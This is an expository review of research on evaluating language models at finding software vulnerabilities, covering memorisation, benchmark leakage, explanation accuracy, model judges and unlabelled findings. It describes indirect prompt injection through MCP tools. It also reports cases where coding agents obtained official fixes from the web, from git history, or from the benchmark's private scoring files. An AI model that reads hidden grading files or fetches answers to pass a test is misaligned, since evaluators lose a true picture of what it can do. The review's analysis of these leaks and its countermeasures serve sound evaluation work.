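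In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the second design to study servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give AI models tools such as web search or access to a company's messages. They looked for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message. A tool passes the text to the model, which may then follow the instructions.

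The MCPSEC system used GPT-5.4 and was not shown the tools' code. It received only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then wrote an attack scenario for every tool it flagged as vulnerable. Human graders judged these scenarios in three stages, and the tools themselves were tested in a fourth.

| Stage | Evidence available | What the researchers judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool's description | Whether the scenario is plausible |
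| 2 | The source code as well | Whether it is still plausible |
| 3 | The tool's behaviour on harmless inputs as well | Whether outside text reaches the model, and how much of it arrives intact |
| 4 | A controlled attack, where one was safe | Whether the tool is vulnerable |

In the first stage, the grader knows no more than the model did, so approval means only that a person finds the same guess reasonable. From the second stage on, the grader may see evidence that contradicts the scenario, such as code that filters the text.

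In the first two stages, the graders rated each tool's risk without seeing MCPSEC's ratings. At least two graders assessed each tool, and they agreed on 83.3% of judgements before discussing them. However, all the graders were researchers on the paper.

The final stage confirmed 95 of the 177 tools as vulnerable, and MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those 95. It could do this without the source code because some t. descriptions nearly reveal the flaw. For example, a tool that returns the text of a web page will pass text written by strangers to the model unless something filters it.

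Zhang and colleagues call a vulnerability "necessary" if every program that fits the available evidence would contain it, and "plausible" if at least one would. For example, the documentation of HotCRP, a system for managing conference papers, describes a search box. The program must turn the user's text into a database query, so a bug that lets users insert their own database commands is plausible, but only the code shows whether the program builds the query safely. A model can therefore do well when the source code is withheld by making sensible inferences, without relying on memory or a shortcut, but it has not found the bug in the code.

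Recall alone may make MCPSEC look better than it is. It flagged 143 tools, including 49 of the 82 that nobody had confirmed as vulnerable. A simpler agent with the same model and descriptions found 81 of the 95 vulnerable tools but flagged 17 of the other 82. The researchers did not attack tools they could not test safely, so some of those 82 may well be vulnerable, and the true false-alarm rates are unknown.

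GPT-5.4 may also have seen the withheld source code in training, because all 20 servers are open-source projects and most are popular.

### Does memory raise the scores?

When the prompt withholds the source code, the code may still be in the model's training data. The training data may also include a description of the CVE that identifies the vulnerable function and explains the bug. In that case, if the prompt names the project and function, the model can describe the bug without being shown any code.

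Szolnoki and Antal used publication dates to test whether memory of the training data helps models. Their benchmark contains about 30,600 Java methods linked to 1,740 CVEs, and each entry includes the CVE's publication date. For each model, they separated the CVEs published before the end of its training data from those published later. If memory helped, a model should score lower on the later CVEs alone than on the whole test sample.

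Most models scored higher. The table shows each model's F1 on a sample of 200 methods and on the methods in that sample that postdate the model's training cutoff.

| Model | Training cutoff | F1, whole sample | F1, later CVEs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| CodeLlama 13B | July 2023 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
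| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | September 2024 | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 0.152 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | September 2024 | 0.138 | 0.186 |

Six of the eight models improved. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of the strongest models improved, but in their results DeepSeek-V3 got slightly worse. CodeLlama's score did not change, probably because the test set begins in July 2023, when CodeLlama's training data ends, so there were few or no earlier CVEs to leave out.

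The researchers suggest that the older CVEs in the test set are harder. That would explain the result, but then the audit could not rule out memorization, because a model could remember some of the older bugs and still score lower on the older group if the rest were difficult. The samples are also small, and F1 depends on how many of the methods in each group are vulnerable. Publication date is an imperfect dividing line, since a fix can appear in a public repository before its CVE record does.

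Testing the same CVEs with and without the source code would avoid the problem of unequal difficulty. If a model could identify a bug from the project and function names alone, memory would be a likely explanation, especially if the names don't suggest the bug.

A model can name the wrong CVE, so the name alone doesn't show which bug it exploited. In two successful MobileCybench runs against wallabag, an app for saving articles, Claude Opus 5 named public CVEs from 2023, but the attacks exploited different bugs.

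### Agents that find the answer instead of the bug

An agent with tools may not need to remember a bug's official fix, because it may be able to find it. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested how well agents repair 112 known bugs from 84 projects. They recorded three ways an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the official fix.

| Where the agent found the fix | What happened | Countermeasure |
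|---|---|---|
| The web | The agent's first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, and the last of them fetched the official fix. | Disable the web tools and isolate the network |
| Git history, the project's record of past changes | The report mentioned an earlier bug, number 56. The agent searched for that number and found a change that matched the official fix. | Delete the history and start a new one with only the buggy version |
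| A configuration file | The agent could read the benchmark's private files, one of which gave the location of the official fix. Its own edits were identical to that fix. | Keep the scoring files where the agent cannot read them |

The second agent acted reasonably. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would also check how the project had fixed a related bug.

An agent without web tools can still download a page with an ordinary command such as `curl`, or fetch the missing history from the project's public repository. The countermeasures therefore include isolating the network.

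These are single cases, and the task was to repair vulnerabilities, not detect them. But such leaks may not be rare. Le and colleagues found that access to private files can affect about 5% of cases in a full run. They also reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets, including five built for AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports that all five left at least one of the study's nine pitfalls unaddressed.

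The same leaks would be hard to notice in a detection benchmark. An agent that had read the official fix could report the right function, line and cause. Its finding would match the label and be correct about the source code, so a grader who checked the explanation against the code would have no reason to reject it. But the finding would not be evidence that the agent can find a bug nobody has fixed yet.

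### Countermeasures in VEX-Bench

Evaluators cannot always cut off an agent's network access. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell if a known vulnerability in a software library affects a project that uses the library. A project may be safe, for instance, because it never calls the vulnerable function. The agent receives the project's source code and a CVE number, and has to look up the vulnerability online.

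The researchers protected the answers in other ways:

- Each agent ran in an isolated container that held none of the labels or scoring files.
- They removed the git history and supplied a single snapshot of the project.
- Security experts wrote the labels for all 75 cases, so the answers were not already online.
- The scoring compared the agent's answer with the label and ran no tests that an agent could tamper with.

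They then checked whether the answers had leaked anyway. Each case came from a public pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. Only three of the 75 pull requests discussed whether the vulnerability was exploitable, and none gave the experts' answer.

Shi and colleagues also tested for memorisation by asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to complete the text of 19 pull requests with web access turned off. One of the 38 completions matched, and only because the text repeated a title already in the prompt. This suggests the models had not memorised the pull requests word for word, though they could still have known facts about the projects or the CVEs.

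A model can guess well even when the answers are hidden. In 53 of the 75 cases the project was not affected, so a program that always answered "not affected" would be right 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time. Testing it without the source code, with only the CVE number and the project's name, would show how much of that 18-point difference came from reading the code.

The protection also weakens over time. Shi and colleagues have put the benchmark's code and data online, and they intend to include the labels in the release. A future agent with web access could look up the labels, so later tests will need new private cases or a way to block the benchmark's pages.

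## Does the model name the right bug?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a C function called `get_conn_text` as vulnerable, but its explanation identified the wrong bug. The real bug is a call to the text-copying function `strncpy`, which reads past the end of a piece of memory. The explanation identified a different call, `sprintf`, as the problem and described the faulty `strncpy` call as "good practice". *Beyond True or False* uses this case to show that a yes-or-no score can hide a wrong explanation. A developer who followed this one would probably change `sprintf` and leave the bug in place.

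Models often reach the correct verdict with an explanation that does not match the known bug. In two studies from 2026, this happened in about a quarter to just over half of correct verdicts. A third study found far fewer such cases, but its method was weaker.

### Grading the verdict and the explanation together

To grade a model's explanation of a bug, a tester needs a reference explanation. For *Beyond True or False*, GPT-5 wrote a short account of each bug's cause from the CVE description, the patch and the developers' discussions. *Beyond True or False* tested models on the vulnerable and patched versions of the 114 CVEs whose accounts human experts had verified, for a total of 228 samples.

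GPT-5 was also the judge, and compared the cause each model gave with the reference account. An explanation could use different wording, but it failed if it named the wrong variable, function or check, or left out an essential step between cause and effect. The researchers then combined the label, the verdict and the explanation as follows.

| Code | Model's verdict | Model's explanation | Counted as |
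|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Matches the reference | Correct flag |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Gives a different cause | Missed bug |
| Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Ignored | Missed bug |
| Patched | Not vulnerable | Ignored | Correct clearance |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Claims the repaired bug is still there | False alarm |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Recognises the repair or reports something else | Correct clearance |

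Under these rules, Sonnet 4.5's answer about `get_conn_text` counts as a missed bug. *From SFT to RL* also counts such answers as errors in both training and evaluation, although its judge has a separate grade for "vulnerable, but wrong cause".

The last row of the table is more debatable. When a model flags patched code for some other problem, it may have found a real bug that nobody labelled, or it may have raised a false alarm. Researchers handle this in different ways:

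- In *MAVUL* (2025), the judge checks only whether the model names the known bug and ignores anything else it reports. A model can therefore list ten suspicions about a vulnerable function and get full credit if one is right.
- Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, count every flag on patched code as a false alarm, although they acknowledge that the code may contain other bugs.
- *VulInstruct* (2025) follows CORRECT's lenient mode and tells the model to set the other problem aside and look again.

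The choice of scoring rule can change a model's false-alarm rate even when its answers stay the same. The choice made little difference in *Beyond True or False*, where the published totals imply that at most 45 of 4,560 answers had a wrong verdict but an acceptable explanation.

### How often the explanation is wrong

*Beyond True or False* tested ten models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged every sample twice, once with a plain question and once with a question that named the type of weakness. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% with the plain question and 26.1% when the question named the weakness. Even Grok-4 gave wrong explanations for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts (30.5%) on the plain question.

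These figures include verdicts that code is safe as well as verdicts that it is vulnerable. With the plain question, the models gave 1,172 correct verdicts but were given only 1,140 vulnerable samples, so some of the correct verdicts must have been about patched code. Some of the 725 errors may therefore be cases where a model correctly called a function safe but for the wrong reason.

The models' verdicts were also correct only 52.5% of the time, when a coin toss would have got 50%, so many of the correct ones will have been lucky guesses. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples on the plain question but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

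Coding agents that can search a project for context may do much better. In an exploratory test, Claude Code and Codex reached F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.81 when the explanation also had to be right. The comparable scores for Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 in the main test were between about 0.29 and 0.50, but the agents appear to have worked on different samples.

Sun and Meng tested whether access to the whole project improves explanations. They used 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched Python functions, with CVEs from 2021 to 2025. In one condition, the model saw only the function. In the other, it formed a hypothesis about the bug and sent a smaller model to search the project for evidence. For each correctly flagged vulnerable function, GPT-4.1 checked the type of bug, location, cause and method of attack in the model's explanation against the CVE description and the patch.

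| Model | Function only: flagged | Right explanation | Flawed | With project: flagged | Right explanation | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 23 | 41% | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 54 | 29 | 46% | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 31 | 26% | 53 | 36 | 32% |

Access to the project raised DeepSeek-V3.2's recall on the 100 vulnerable functions from 39% to 80% when any flag that matched the benchmark's label counted. When the explanation also had to be right, recall rose only from 23% to 36%.

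Every model explained more bugs correctly when it could search the project, but the share of flawed explanations did not fall. Sun and Meng suggest that the extra bugs were harder to explain. In flawed explanations, the models often defaulted to "insufficient input validation", whatever the actual bug.

CVE-2021-43781, a vulnerability in the Python package `invenio-drafts-resources`, shows why a generic answer is unhelpful. The package's `publish` function checks whether a user may publish in general, but not whether they may publish the particular draft. By default, anyone passes the general check. A model that blamed poor input validation would match the label, but a developer could validate every input and still let users publish other people's drafts.

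### A study that found far fewer errors

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They graded 986 explanations by hand and gave 928 (94%) the top mark for correctness, which required the right type, location and root cause. The explanations came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, all cheaper versions of their makers' leading models.

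The study's results warrant caution, partly because one person did all the grading. Every function in the study was vulnerable, so the models had no chance to report a bug in safe code, and a program that flagged everything would have got a perfect F1. The CVEs were also public, and Lira and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been in the models' training data.

The models could have done so well with so little code because they remembered the bugs from training. The prompts for the graded explanations contained only one function, although the researchers had set out to study bugs that depend on several. In one of their examples, a function reports success but returns a null pointer, and the crash happens in a caller that doesn't check for it. Nobody can tell from the first function alone whether its behaviour is unsafe, but a model that knew the CVE could still describe the bug.

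Lenient grading is another possible explanation, and the models may also have been better at this task. Having a second person grade the same answers without seeing the first marks would help show how much the grading contributed.

### Matching a reference and checking the code

All three studies compare the model's explanation with a written reference. This is a stricter test than matching a yes-or-no label, but the reference is in effect a more detailed label, and it can be wrong or incomplete.

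As with the invented function `greet`, a model passes if it repeats an error in the reference and fails if it reports a different, real bug. Sun and Meng say they count a plausible but different vulnerability as a wrong explanation, so some of the explanations they mark as flawed may describe real bugs.

A CWE category is a worse reference than a written account of the bug. *VULPO* (2025), which describes a method for training detection models, avoids using CWE categories because public databases disagree about which one a CVE belongs to and because the categories overlap. Models also often identify the right bug but give the wrong category, or name the right general category but get the cause wrong.

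The alternative is to check the model's explanation against the supplied code. If a model says that a function uses memory after freeing it, a tester can look for the line that frees the memory, the line that uses it, and a path from the first to the second. This tests whether the explanation is right about the code, and it needs no reference explanation. However, the model's claims must be precise enough to check, and the test doesn't show whether the bug is the labelled one.

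### How VERA checks claims against the code

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system built to automate this kind of check. The paper illustrates the problem with a function, `evict_entry`, that deletes an entry from a cache. `evict_entry` calls `cache_remove`, which only takes the entry out of an index, but a misleading comment beside the call says "removes entry". The function later frees the entry's memory and then tries to write the entry's name to a log. This is a use-after-free bug, because the program reads memory it has already freed.

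The model flagged the function and correctly identified the bug as a use-after-free. But it relied on the comment, treated `cache_remove` as having freed the entry, and put the bug in the wrong place. A second model, acting as judge, relied on the same comment and wrongly accepted the explanation.

With VERA, the model fills in a structured record instead of writing prose. For memory bugs, each piece of memory is in one of three states: not yet allocated, allocated or freed. The states give each bug a definition that a program can check:

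- **Use-after-free:** the program accesses memory that is in the freed state.
- **Double free:** the program frees memory that is already in the freed state.
- **Memory leak:** memory is still allocated, but no pointer that the program can use leads to it.

The record lists the relevant pointers and operations, then each change of state along each path through the function. It ends with a judgement on each type of bug and the final verdict. For `evict_entry`, the model's mistake appears as an explicit entry that `cache_remove` changed the memory from allocated to freed. A program can then look for an operation that frees the memory and report that there is none.

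VERA applies eight checks to each record.

| Check | What it tests | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The record lists the relevant pointers and operations, and they exist in the code | Program |
| Assumptions | No claim depends on facts outside the supplied code | Language model |
| Paths | Every step belongs to a path that the record has declared | Program |
| Dead code | No evidence comes from code that can never run | Program |
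| Completeness | The record doesn't skip an operation on a pointer it is following | Program |
| State changes | Each change follows from a real operation, in the right order | Program |
| Aliases | Two pointers to the same memory always have the same state | Language model |
| Verdict | The verdict follows from the rest of the record | Mostly program |

To test VERA's checks, Hu and colleagues planted errors in records and counted how many the checks caught. The checks on paths, state changes and verdicts caught all of them. The checks on scope and completeness caught between 53% and 71%, depending on the type of bug. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, the assumptions check caught 20% to 47%, and the alias check 17% to 33%.

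A record can pass all eight checks and still contain false claims. VERA often misses unsupported assumptions about other functions, and such assumptions are common when a model is given only part of a program. VERA also reads the code without running it, so it cannot confirm that an attacker could trigger the bug.

### What people found in 64 pairs of functions

Hu and colleagues also had two security experts read the models' ordinary prose explanations. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B each judged 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, all involving use-after-free bugs. The models gave the right verdict 46% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, but identified the correct type of bug in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

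Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of answers relied on claims that the supplied code could not confirm. For instance, Sonnet 5 classified the Linux function `disk_seqf_stop` as not vulnerable on the grounds that the kernel always calls such functions with a valid pointer. That may be true, but a reader would have to check code elsewhere in the kernel to find out.

Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as CVEs or known fixes, in 44% of its answers, and the experts judged 61% of those claims to be wrong. The other three models did this in at most 2% of answers. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the published results support a figure that high only for Sonnet 5's outside citations.

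A wrong CVE number can make a report look better researched than it is. Deciding that a citation is wrong takes care, as one of the paper's examples shows. Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a Linux function, `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues call the citation an error because that CVE is a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free. In a reference-counting defect, the program loses track of how many users a piece of memory has.

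However, according to the public description of CVE-2019-6974, the reference-counting mistake is in this same function and leads to a use-after-free. If both versions in the benchmark are older than the fix for that CVE, Sonnet 5 may have been right about the code both times. It would still have failed to name the labelled bug.

### Errors behind right and wrong verdicts

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on records from six models, using pairs of functions with five types of memory and resource bugs. They left out the assumptions and alias checks because these had performed poorly. The table shows how often records failed each remaining check.

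| Check | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | 0% | 0% |
| Completeness | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict | 64% | 59% |

Errors were as common in the reasoning for correct verdicts as in the reasoning for wrong ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. That is plausible, but the table does not show that half of the correct verdicts named the wrong bug, because a record can describe the bug correctly and still fail the scope check by leaving out one relevant pointer.

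Error rates would also tend to be nearly equal if many of the correct verdicts were lucky guesses. In the experts' audit, the models' accuracy was close to chance. The comparison might give a different result for a model that was usually right.

The result also makes VERA less useful for filtering hallucinated reports out of a large batch, which Hu and colleagues suggest analysts could do. If correct and wrong verdicts fail the checks equally often, discarding the failures would leave the accuracy of the remaining reports almost unchanged. VERA would be more useful for showing an analyst which claims to check first.

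### How reliable are model judges?

A model judge that has a reference explanation usually agrees with people. In *Beyond True or False*, experts checked 200 of GPT-5's acceptances and 200 of its rejections, and overturned 1.5% of the acceptances and 9% of the rejections. Sun and Meng compared 50 of a model judge's decisions with those of two researchers, who agreed with the judge on 96% and 94% of them and with each other on 92%. Li and colleagues report that the judge in CORRECT was right about 91 of 99 explanations.

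Judges seem more likely to reject a correct explanation than to accept a wrong one. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge agreed with two annotators on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers also checked every finding the judge accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake.

Studies that use such judges may therefore slightly overstate how often explanations are wrong. If GPT-5's error rates were the same for correct verdicts as for all answers, the 30.3% in *Beyond True or False* would fall to about 29%. If all of GPT-5's wrongful rejections concerned correct verdicts, the share would be about 21%, which is still substantial.

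Judges are much less consistent when they have no reference and must look for errors themselves. Hu and colleagues gave three judge models the same prose explanations with two different sets of instructions, one general and one that went through the types of error step by step. In 57% to 76% of cases, depending on the judge, the two sets led to different conclusions about whether the explanation contained an error.

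In the reported results, judges with the general instructions missed 87% of the flawed cases that VERA detected. This figure depends on VERA's decisions being correct. The judges read prose explanations while VERA read structured records, so the comparison does not measure the quality of the judging alone.

### When the explanation did not produce the verdict

A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. If a prompt asks for the verdict first, as Cichoń and Dmitruk's did, the model may use the explanation to justify the verdict it has already given. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), every model tested sometimes reasoned correctly about the code and then gave the wrong answer.

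A good explanation of a bug may still give a misleading picture of what the model relied on to find it. This doesn't affect whether the finding is correct, and a developer can fix the bug if it is at the reported location. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model will find similar bugs elsewhere.

Researchers can test whether a model names the right bug by changing features of the code that should not matter. *Beyond True or False* used 100 small programs written to contain known flaws. The researchers renamed variables, added code that never runs and made other changes that left each bug intact. The F1 for verdicts with correct explanations fell by an average of 26.7 percentage points with the plain question and 14.5 points when the question named the type of weakness.

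Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 23% on the plain question, but only from 96% to 80% with the hint. Many of its correct explanations had evidently depended on how the code looked. But the programs were artificial, so the size of the drop may differ for real software.

### Partly right explanations and real but wrong lines

An explanation can contain an error and still help a developer find the bug. An early version of X-LocVul, a system that detects, locates and explains bugs in C and C++ code, correctly reported a missing bounds check in the network tool tcpdump, but called the resulting out-of-bounds read a "buffer overflow", which usually means an invalid write. A strict judge might reject the explanation for using the wrong term, though the description of the missing check could lead a developer to the right repair.

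Scoring each part of an explanation separately shows which parts the model got right. *VULPO* gives a weight of 0.4 to the verdict, 0.2 to the location and 0.4 to the cause. A model that correctly flags a function as vulnerable but gets both the location and the cause wrong scores 0.4, and one that gets only the location wrong scores 0.8. These weights are a choice, so reporting the separate scores is more informative than reporting the total alone.

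The location needs its own check because a line can be in the code without being the faulty one. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) found that 91% of the lines its system generated did not exactly match any line in the function. The system then replaced each generated line with the most similar real one, so its top choice was always a line from the source, but that choice was the annotated vulnerable line in only 84% of cases.

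Le and Huynh also tested how such a line affects the explanation. A small model explained 50 vulnerable functions under several conditions, and two people graded the explanations without being told which condition each came from. The table shows average marks on a scale of 1 to 5 and the share of explanations with an unsupported claim.

| What the model received | Evidence from the code | Root cause | Unsupported claim |
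|---|---|---|---|
| The function only | 2.27 | 1.40 | 90% |
| The function and a predicted line | 3.42 | 1.34 | 90% |
| The function, the true line and the true category | 4.43 | 1.86 | 87% |

The predicted line made the explanations look better supported but no more accurate about the cause. Even with the true line and category, 87% of the explanations contained an unsupported claim. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about leading models. But with any model, a grader who gives credit for quoting real code could accept a wrong explanation, because the quoted line may not be the bug.

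## How should a finding be judged when it matches no label?

A finding that matches no label may be a false alarm or a real bug that nobody has recorded. Both score the same, so a tester needs other evidence. The best evidence is an input that triggers the bug through a route open to real users, together with the maintainers' agreement that it is a bug. Unmatched findings are often right. In PROBE, Paina and colleagues' benchmark of ordinary software bugs, more than 90% of the models' findings matched no known bug, yet a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings it decided on.

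### Why real bugs count as false positives

A scorer that compares findings with a reference set treats every unmatched finding as a mistake. That is fair only if the set lists every bug in the code, which is impossible to guarantee for a real program. Suppose a share m of a model's findings match the set. The share that describe real bugs is then

m × (share of matched findings that are real) + (1 − m) × (share of unmatched findings that are real)

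With figures close to PROBE's, this is 0.07 × 0.96 + 0.93 × 0.84, or about 0.85, but the model's precision against the reference set would be only 0.07.

The same thing happens with vulnerabilities. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, ran several AI tools on an old version of wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Their original reference set had nine vulnerabilities, and a tool from Anthropic that used Claude Opus 4.8 found none of them. They then expanded the set to 64 using wolfSSL's later release notes, and the tool got credit for 15. A finding only had to name the right file and function to count as a match, so some of the 15 may be different bugs in the same function.

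*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* checked unmatched findings by hand. Its tool, CREED, examined 50 functions with known vulnerabilities and often reported several problems in each, so the researchers read the first finding for every function. Of these 50 findings, 23 matched the known vulnerability, 14 described a different real vulnerability and 13 were false. Precision is 46% if only matches count as correct and 74% if all real vulnerabilities do. The researchers were judging their own tool, but developers had already patched 11 of the 14 other vulnerabilities.

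### How PROBE scored ten models

PROBE's reference set contains 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed in the 18 months after the snapshot. Few of them are security vulnerabilities, and PROBE's 20 projects use languages that prevent most memory errors, so its results are only indirect evidence about vulnerability detection in C code.

An agent that had to audit a whole project in one session reported very little and found under 1% of the known bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 smaller audits, each covering one file or a group of files.

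They matched findings to known bugs in two steps. A filter compared each finding with each known bug in the same project by line numbers, description and code, and discarded pairs with little in common. Gemini 3.5 Flash then read the remaining pairs and decided whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. In a test with 67 matches that experts had verified, this method had an average precision of 98.8% and recall of 97.6%. Matching errors therefore can't explain much of the models' low precision.

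To find out whether the unmatched findings were real, the researchers drew 100 findings from each of nine models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each finding and were told to demonstrate the bug using input that a real user could supply. If they disagreed, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra judged the finding, and if those two also disagreed, the result was inconclusive. The last column of the table excludes inconclusive results.

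| Model | Findings | Recall | Precision against the reference set | Confirmed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,093 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 89% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 6,029 | 15.8% | 7.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6,675 | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,867 | 9.8% | 6.4% | 73% |
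| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 71% |

The tenth model, Claude Opus 5, audited only five projects because of cost. No model exceeded 8.1% precision on the full set, and GPT-5.6 Sol with more reasoning effort had the highest recall, at 20.8%.

The reference set hides large differences between models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are about one percentage point apart in precision, but the panel rejected 5% of GPT-5.4's findings and 36% of Sonnet's. The second difference matters much more to someone who has to read the reports.

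### How far to trust the panel

One of the researchers graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts or which model had produced each finding.

| Researcher's verdict | Panel confirmed | Panel rejected | Panel inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Not real | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Unsure | 35 | 5 | 3 |

The researcher and the panel agreed on 122 of the 131 findings that both decided, or 93%. But in all nine disagreements the panel accepted a finding that the researcher rejected, and it also accepted 35 findings that the researcher was unsure about. The panel probably accepts somewhat too many findings. Leaving out undecided cases, the panel confirmed 86% of this sample and the researcher confirmed 75%.

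Even if every finding the researcher was unsure about were false, 57% of the sample would still be real. The main result therefore holds under this much stricter reading, although the 84% figure may not.

### What a perfect bug finder would score

Maintainers keep fixing old bugs after the 18 months end, so even a perfect finder would have many unmatched findings. Paina and colleagues estimated how many such fixes are still to come. They recorded when maintainers fixed each known bug, measuring time in bug-fixing commits because projects are busier in some months than others. They then fitted three standard curves to the data and extended them into the future.

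The curves predict that maintainers would fix between 5,195 and 5,884 of the snapshot's bugs within five years, and between 7,197 and 9,389 within ten. A finder that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision between

2,457 ÷ 9,389 = 26%  and  2,457 ÷ 5,195 = 47%

This "perfect" finder reports only bugs that people would eventually fix. A finder that reported every real bug could score much lower. The curves fit the observed fixes similarly well, but their estimates of how many bugs will eventually be fixed range from 13,000 to almost 750,000, so we can learn little from the data about how many bugs the code contains.

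Even if the reference set included ten years of fixes, the models' precision would rise only from about 7% to between 21% and 27%. At the current pace of fixes, more than two-thirds of the real bugs they report would still be unfixed after a decade.

Models also tend to report different kinds of bugs than maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while missing support for a valid kind of input makes up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues take this as a sign of what maintainers consider important. It could also reflect how bugs are found, since users are more likely to complain about a feature that fails than about a slightly wrong result. Either way, a bug that the panel confirms as real may not be one that anyone needs fixed.

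### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose the benchmark labels an invented function, `greet`, "buffer overflow", but the model reports the unsafe call `printf(buf)`. The table lists evidence that could support this unlabelled finding, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible reading | `printf` would treat the name as a template | Whether a stranger's text can reach this line |
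| An argument that the code is reachable | A list of the calls that carry a name from the network to `greet` | Whether the argument overlooks a check along the way |
| A trigger in an artificial harness | A small test program calls `greet` with a name full of `%s` codes, and it crashes | Whether the real program would ever pass on such a name |
| A trigger from a real entry point | A tester sends the name over the network, and the server crashes | Whether the project considers this a security problem |
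| Acceptance by the maintainer | The maintainer confirms the flaw and repairs it | How serious the flaw is, and whether the repair is complete |

A plausible reading is weak evidence partly because models' judgments of the same code vary between runs. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge the same 8,115 places in Pillow, a Python imaging library, ten times. Each run reported between 125 and 147 bugs. Together the runs reported 243 different bugs, but only 56 appeared in all ten. Nearly all the variation came from the model calling the same code a bug in one run and a false alarm in another.

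A model may also describe a function correctly but be wrong about the program as a whole. In 10 of CREED's 13 false findings, the tool correctly described what would cause a problem, but a caller or a called function prevented it. A careful reachability argument should rule these out.

Acceptance by the maintainers comes last because they know what the program is supposed to do and who can use it. But a maintainer may accept a harmless extra check without establishing that it was necessary. Acceptance is stronger evidence when the bug has also been triggered from a real entry point.

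### How many findings pass each test

With Wu and colleagues' system, BUGSTONE-E2E, the number of accepted findings falls quickly as the standard of proof rises. The system turns past vulnerability fixes into 1,033 rules about dangerous coding patterns and searches for code that matches them. A model reads each match and reports those it classifies as vulnerable. Other agents then build the program and try to produce a crash, a memory-error report or another sign that the fault occurred.

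The system scanned 14 projects, including FreeBSD, PyTorch and OpenSSL, and reported 2,933 distinct findings.

| Result | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 808 | 28% |
| Rejected as not a bug or not exploitable | 1,099 | 37% |
| Reachability argument, but no evidence from running the code | 382 | 13% |
| Evidence from running the code | 644 | 22% |

Of the 644 findings in the last row, 224 had a working proof of concept, and the system rated 62 of those as confirmed exploitable. Between 2% and 22% of the original findings count as confirmed, depending on the standard. None of these counts reflects a maintainer's verdict.

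The categories don't exactly match the five kinds of evidence. "Evidence from running the code" doesn't distinguish a test program from a real entry point. The rejected group also combines findings judged "not a bug", which are wrong about the code, with findings judged "not exploitable", which may correctly describe a defect that an attacker can't use. A benchmark that measures source correctness would need to separate the two.

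### Requiring a trigger from the program's boundary

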